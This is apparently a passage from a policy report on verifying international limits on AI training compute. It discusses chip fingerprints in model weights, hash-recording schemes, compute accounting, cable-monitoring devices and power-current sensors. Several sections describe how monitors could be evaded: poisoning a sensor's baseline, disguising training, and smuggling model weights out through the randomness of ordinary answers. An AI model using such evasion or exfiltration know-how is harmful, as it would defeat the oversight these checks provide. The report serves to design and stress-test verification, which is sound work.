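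When a model's size and training data are secret, an inspector who estimates its training computation from its performance could be far off, as V3 shows. DeepSeek reported that V3's base version, before its final training, was the strongest open model available, especially at programming and mathematics. Its rivals included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and, by the formula above, took about 11 times as much computation per token to train. An inspector who used Llama as a yardstick would have looked for a much larger run than the one DeepSeek carried out.

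DeepSeek attributes the savings to the model's design, to less precise arithmetic, and to software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data. Another developer could copy these methods from the published report without buying more chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this kind of algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

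Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, weakens the link further. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which works through problems in long chains of reasoning, to improve V3's own reasoning. All of V3's final training took about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of its total. V3's reasoning ability therefore depends partly on computation that went into R1 and is not counted in V3's total. The model being imitated can also belong to another company. Washington has accused Chinese developers of training systems to imitate American models, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). If a developer did that, part of the computation behind its model would have taken place in somebody else's data centre.

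### A trace in the starting values

Unemployment Labs' main finding is closer to a lasting trace than anything on the disks. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking values calculated from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same values. A GPU divides this work among thousands of threads, which take turns filling positions in the model. Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that for a large model, the GPU uses 2,048 threads for each of its processor cores.

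| Nvidia chips | Generation | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H800, H100 SXM, H200 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 |

In simplified terms, the first thread fills position 1 and then moves to position 270,337 on an H800 or position 303,105 on a B200. The same seed therefore puts the same values in different places on different chips.

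Training changes most of a model's initial weights but leaves a few almost untouched, such as those for words that never appeared in the training text. Others remain weakly related to their initial values. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on weights they had kept out of the search. With so many attempts, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. For six recent Chinese models that matched Blackwell chips, the strongest results ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

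This trace arises unintentionally and remains in every copy of the file, but it comes from the first moments of a run. A developer could create the starting values on one chip and train the model on another, and several kinds of chip can work on the same model. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C processors had further trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Now that the method is public, a developer with something to hide could also generate the starting values on an older chip and copy them across.

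V3's fingerprint matches Hopper chips, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account. But the H800, the H100 SXM and the H200 all have 132 cores, so the fingerprint cannot show whether V3 was trained on chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China in 2023.

A model's answers can also carry traces of the hardware, because computers round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* reports experiments on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Repeated runs on the same set-up nearly always gave results identical to the last bit, and the differences between set-ups were consistent. An inspector could use this to check a claim about how somebody produced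 an answer, but would need detailed numerical results and a way to repeat the calculation.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The fingerprints have become evidence in an unresolved argument about which chips DeepSeek uses and how it gets them. In December 2025 the news outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and carried into China. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about the report. According to China Money Network, Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". American officials and press reports also alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, which need an American licence for export to China, but none published technical evidence.

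Unemployment Labs found that the weights of both DeepSeek V4 models released in April 2026 had the layout that Nvidia's Blackwell chips produce. A specially configured AMD chip can produce the same layout, so for the smaller model, V4-Flash, the researchers checked 377 values on which the two makers' chips give slightly different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's version in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The researchers could not rule out AMD chips in the same way for V4-Pro, although they consider their use very unlikely.

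Somebody therefore almost certainly created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell chip, but this doesn't show that the chip was smuggled. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia processors in South-East Asia, and American rules restricted this much less before they changed in November 2026. So Unemployment Labs makes no finding about where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anybody broke the law.

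V3's technical report does not show how many chips DeepSeek had in 2024 either. DeepSeek used the 2,048 H800s for a single run, and a company that owned 20,000 could truthfully report the same figure.

The fingerprint may also become less useful if Chinese developers move away from Nvidia. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority and he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026. The Information reported his remarks in *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, citing two people. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on other specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights.

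### If the developer keeps the model secret

Outsiders could examine V3 and V4 only because DeepSeek released them. A government breaking an agreement would have every reason to withhold the model's weights, token count and test results. It could release a smaller model distilled from the secret one, and nobody could work out how much compute the larger run used from the smaller model's size and training data.

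The secret file would be easy to move. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, so the result of 57 days of training on 2,048 chips fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who found the drive would know that the model existed, and they might identify the kind of chip that produced its starting values. But they could not tell from the file alone in which building the model was trained, or whether the drive's owner had trained it or copied it from someone else.

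## Recording computations as they run: building the trace that nature does not supply

A finished model does not show whose chips trained it, but the chips could record their part in the training as it happens. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could use such records to enforce rules on large training runs. Chinchilla is a language model that the AI developer DeepMind described in 2022. The scheme is a form of flow verification, because it checks what the chips computed as well as who owns them.

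### How the scheme works

The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread them over many chips. Each chip holds part of the model, and that part changes with every step of training. Shavit proposes to use this as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it briefly and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any of the weights change, and saves it where the owner cannot alter it.
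2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training: the data in order, the settings, and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the transcript of the run that led to it.
5. Inspectors choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and see whether they end up with nearly the same weights.

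The weights have to be recorded at random moments because a cheater who knew the schedule could swap in harmless ones just beforehand. A hash of the weights reveals nothing about the model, but the developer cannot later present different weights that match it. To protect trade secrets, the training is repeated on computers that both sides trust, which have no outside connection and report only whether the checks succeeded. Inspectors could learn from a genuine transcript how much computation a run used and what data went into it, which heat and worn transistors could not show.

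The last step, repeating the run and comparing the results, is the least secure. Because of small hardware variations, a repeated run never matches the original exactly, so inspectors have to accept a small difference, and a cheater may find a false transcript that falls within it. A developer could also present one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the previous one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random values generated from a seed. Developers could also log a hash of their training data before they begin, so they could not choose data afterwards to fit the result. This is harder when a model generates its own training data as it learns. Researchers had already defeated an early version of the repeat-and-compare test, and Shavit left the design of a secure one as an open problem.

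Baker and colleagues describe further tests in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. For example, a model should best remember the data it saw most recently, so inspectors can check whether it does. Experiments on such tests have been limited.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose a forbidden run used 1% of the chips. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they include at least one from the run is:

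1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If a run used 1% of a stock of chips, a random sample of 459 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one that took part. The sample size is the same for a stock of a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

The calculation assumes that every chip in the run saved a hash. In Shavit's main example, each chip saves one every ten days on average, so after a 30-day run about 5% of the chips would have saved none. Inspectors would then need to check 483 chips. They must also be able to choose which chips to check, recognise tampering and detect a false transcript.

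Above all, inspectors must draw their sample from all the chips that could have taken part. If the owner did half the work on chips missing from the inspectors' list, 459 checks would have only about a 90% chance of success. If the owner did all of it on such chips, the chance would be zero, however many listed chips they checked.

As the stock of chips grows, a run of a given size uses a smaller share of them. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The estimates apply only to runs that reach at least twice the stated limit, because hashes recorded before a run passes the limit are not incriminating.

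| Limit on a run | Checks a year among 100,000 H100s | Checks a year among 10 million H100s |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (Chinchilla) | 13,300 | 1.33 million |

Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could enforce a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But Shavit assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's growth forecast implies 60 million by the end of 2026, which would require twice as many inspectors. Also lowering the limit to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would raise the number to about 4,600.

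### Why the chips may be poor witnesses

This scheme relies on the owner's chips to report the owner's activity. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips several times. A government may also distrust chips designed or made by a rival country's companies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

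Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode, called confidential computing, that can help prove which program ran on the chip. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that such modes did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, and a large training run uses thousands.

Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that monitor the chips from outside. They divide verification into confirming four things: that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. A cheater would exploit whichever of these inspectors check least well, so excellent checks on declared work cannot make up for a poor search for hidden clusters.

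One proposal for known data centres is compute accounting, which checks whether the hours a chip spent on declared jobs add up to the hours it was running.

Suppose 1,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take about 694,000 chip-hours, which seems to account for almost all the time. But if the operator secretly reached 50%, the run took only 556,000 chip-hours. That leaves 164,000 chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

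Uncertainty about efficiency causes the same problem as the badly measured waste in South Africa's uranium accounts. If inspectors assumed that every operator was highly efficient, an honest operator with slower software would appear to be hiding something.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A data centre's network cables are another place to make records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the owner kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to produce the data behind them for checking. The design builds on work including a 2025 proposal by Harack and others to add verification hardware to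 data centres and check the results in a data centre that both sides trust.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, give the owner a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors. The owner can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else leaks out. Where the device needs random numbers, each side contributes its own, so neither can control the result.

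*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, extends the design. The owner would put the requested data into a sealed facility inside the data centre, containing at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The owner, the inspectors and a third party would each trust a different set. Every set would repeat the computation and check it against the rules, and no result would leave the facility unless the sets agreed. Cankaya aims for a system that works with existing hardware, takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built one to test those targets.

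The device on the cables would make it harder to get a finished model out, but it would not stop a hidden training run. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

An owner might also hide the model in ordinary answers to customers. AI models choose words partly at random, and when inspectors repeat a computation, small rounding differences leave some room for a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that room at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, or a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every answer carries part of the model.

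Repeating a computation exactly would close the gap. This is already possible when a trained model answers requests under fixed conditions, and DeepSeek has published software for it. A commenter on the working draft accepted this but argued that training would be much harder to repeat. The commenter also warned that if software judges whether the work was lawful, a cheater could pass off violations as false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. The draft leaves open how inspectors would tell a deliberate violation from a malfunction.

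### What the tests show

Researchers have gone furthest in testing sensors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the current patterns of the chip's two permitted activities, serving a finished model and standing idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

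The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip served the model for only about half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one sensor each would give inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The model also had only 168 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has about 4,000 times as many.

A dishonest owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording made the monitor miss all of the best-disguised training, and it raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors control that recording and regularly test the monitor with disguised training of their own.

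Other researchers have trained programs on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that one program identified training with 97% accuracy from a GPU's current, and another with 98% accuracy from the chip's own activity readings. When the work was disguised in a way their examples did not include, detection fell as low as 48% for the first program and 43% for the second. An additional test of the current raised detection to at least 98%.

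Cryptography might eventually remove the need for the sealed facility, because a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that a computation was correct without revealing the data or weights. The working draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000. If all 11,000 sampled requests passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. But the fleet would handle about 17 billion requests a day, so nearly five million could still be violations. Sampling would catch a large forbidden project much more reliably than a few dangerous requests.

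The cable device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while one data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits. Similar filtering equipment already works at that speed, but Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs testing.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a simpler fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify. The owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they are off. This needs little new technology, but the owner loses all the lawful work the chips could have done.

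### Counting chips and checking their work

Stock verification and flow verification catch different violations and require owners to reveal different things:

| | Stock verification | Flow verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it can catch | Missing, smuggled or unregistered chips | Forbidden or unreported work on registered chips |
| What it misses | Forbidden work in a registered data centre | Work on chips that nobody monitors |
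| What owners must reveal | Serial numbers, locations and transfers | Hashes and, for sampled jobs, the weights, data and code, inside a protected computer |
| Main costs | Tracking chips and visiting sites | Recording equipment, storage and repeated computation |

Owners have much less to lose from revealing where their chips are than from letting inspectors check what the chips compute. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates location checks based on a chip's reply time as "not invasive". Inspectors who check the computation need some access to the weights and data that developers guard most closely, so even a small leak could be serious.

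Both methods become harder as algorithms improve. Inspectors counting chips have to find smaller groups, while those checking computations have to sample more chips and do more precise accounting. The hidden run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in the accounting example would be legal under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, but not under 10<sup>23</sup>.

Still, flow verification has an advantage at registered sites, because inspectors know where to look and the equipment is already in place.

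### Chips without recorders

All these records exist only if somebody has installed the recording equipment or software. An undeclared enrichment plant sheds uranium particles even if no inspector knows it exists, but an undeclared AI chip without a recorder produces no hashes or transcripts. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared compute from the scope of their design. Shavit acknowledges that many older chips lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to find some of them. These chips limit how small a forbidden run the scheme could reliably detect.

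People might reveal computations that the equipment misses. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues propose rely mainly on human sources: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, any of whom might have noticed a large undeclared project. But a government could use a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect automation may reduce the number of people needed.

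A more systematic answer is to track every new chip from the factory, as the draft agreement would also require. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips with 14-nanometre or finer processes. If unfinished chips disappeared on the way to the buyer, the last company to hold them would be responsible. Over time, inspectors would know who owned most of the world's chips.

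Suppose inspectors tracked every chip sold after 2025 but none of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by then. If the world's stock tripled each year, the untracked share would fall to a third after one year and a ninth after two. But the number of untracked chips would hardly change, and a cheater needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's total that is.

The old chips would not wear out quickly either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, half the chips would still work after about four years of constant use. If the required computation fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the surviving half could then achieve about 40 times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

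Tracking new chips would therefore not permanently prevent a government from building a model that is dangerous by today's standards. Baker and colleagues accept that no system is likely to do this. They think verification should instead focus on the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before others catch up. Tracking new chips suits that purpose much better, because the old chips would become less adequate for training the most advanced models as developers used more and faster chips.

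This would work only if every major chipmaking country took part, including China, and if tracking began soon. As long as the stock of chips triples each year, each year of delay adds twice as many untracked chips as existed at the start of that year.
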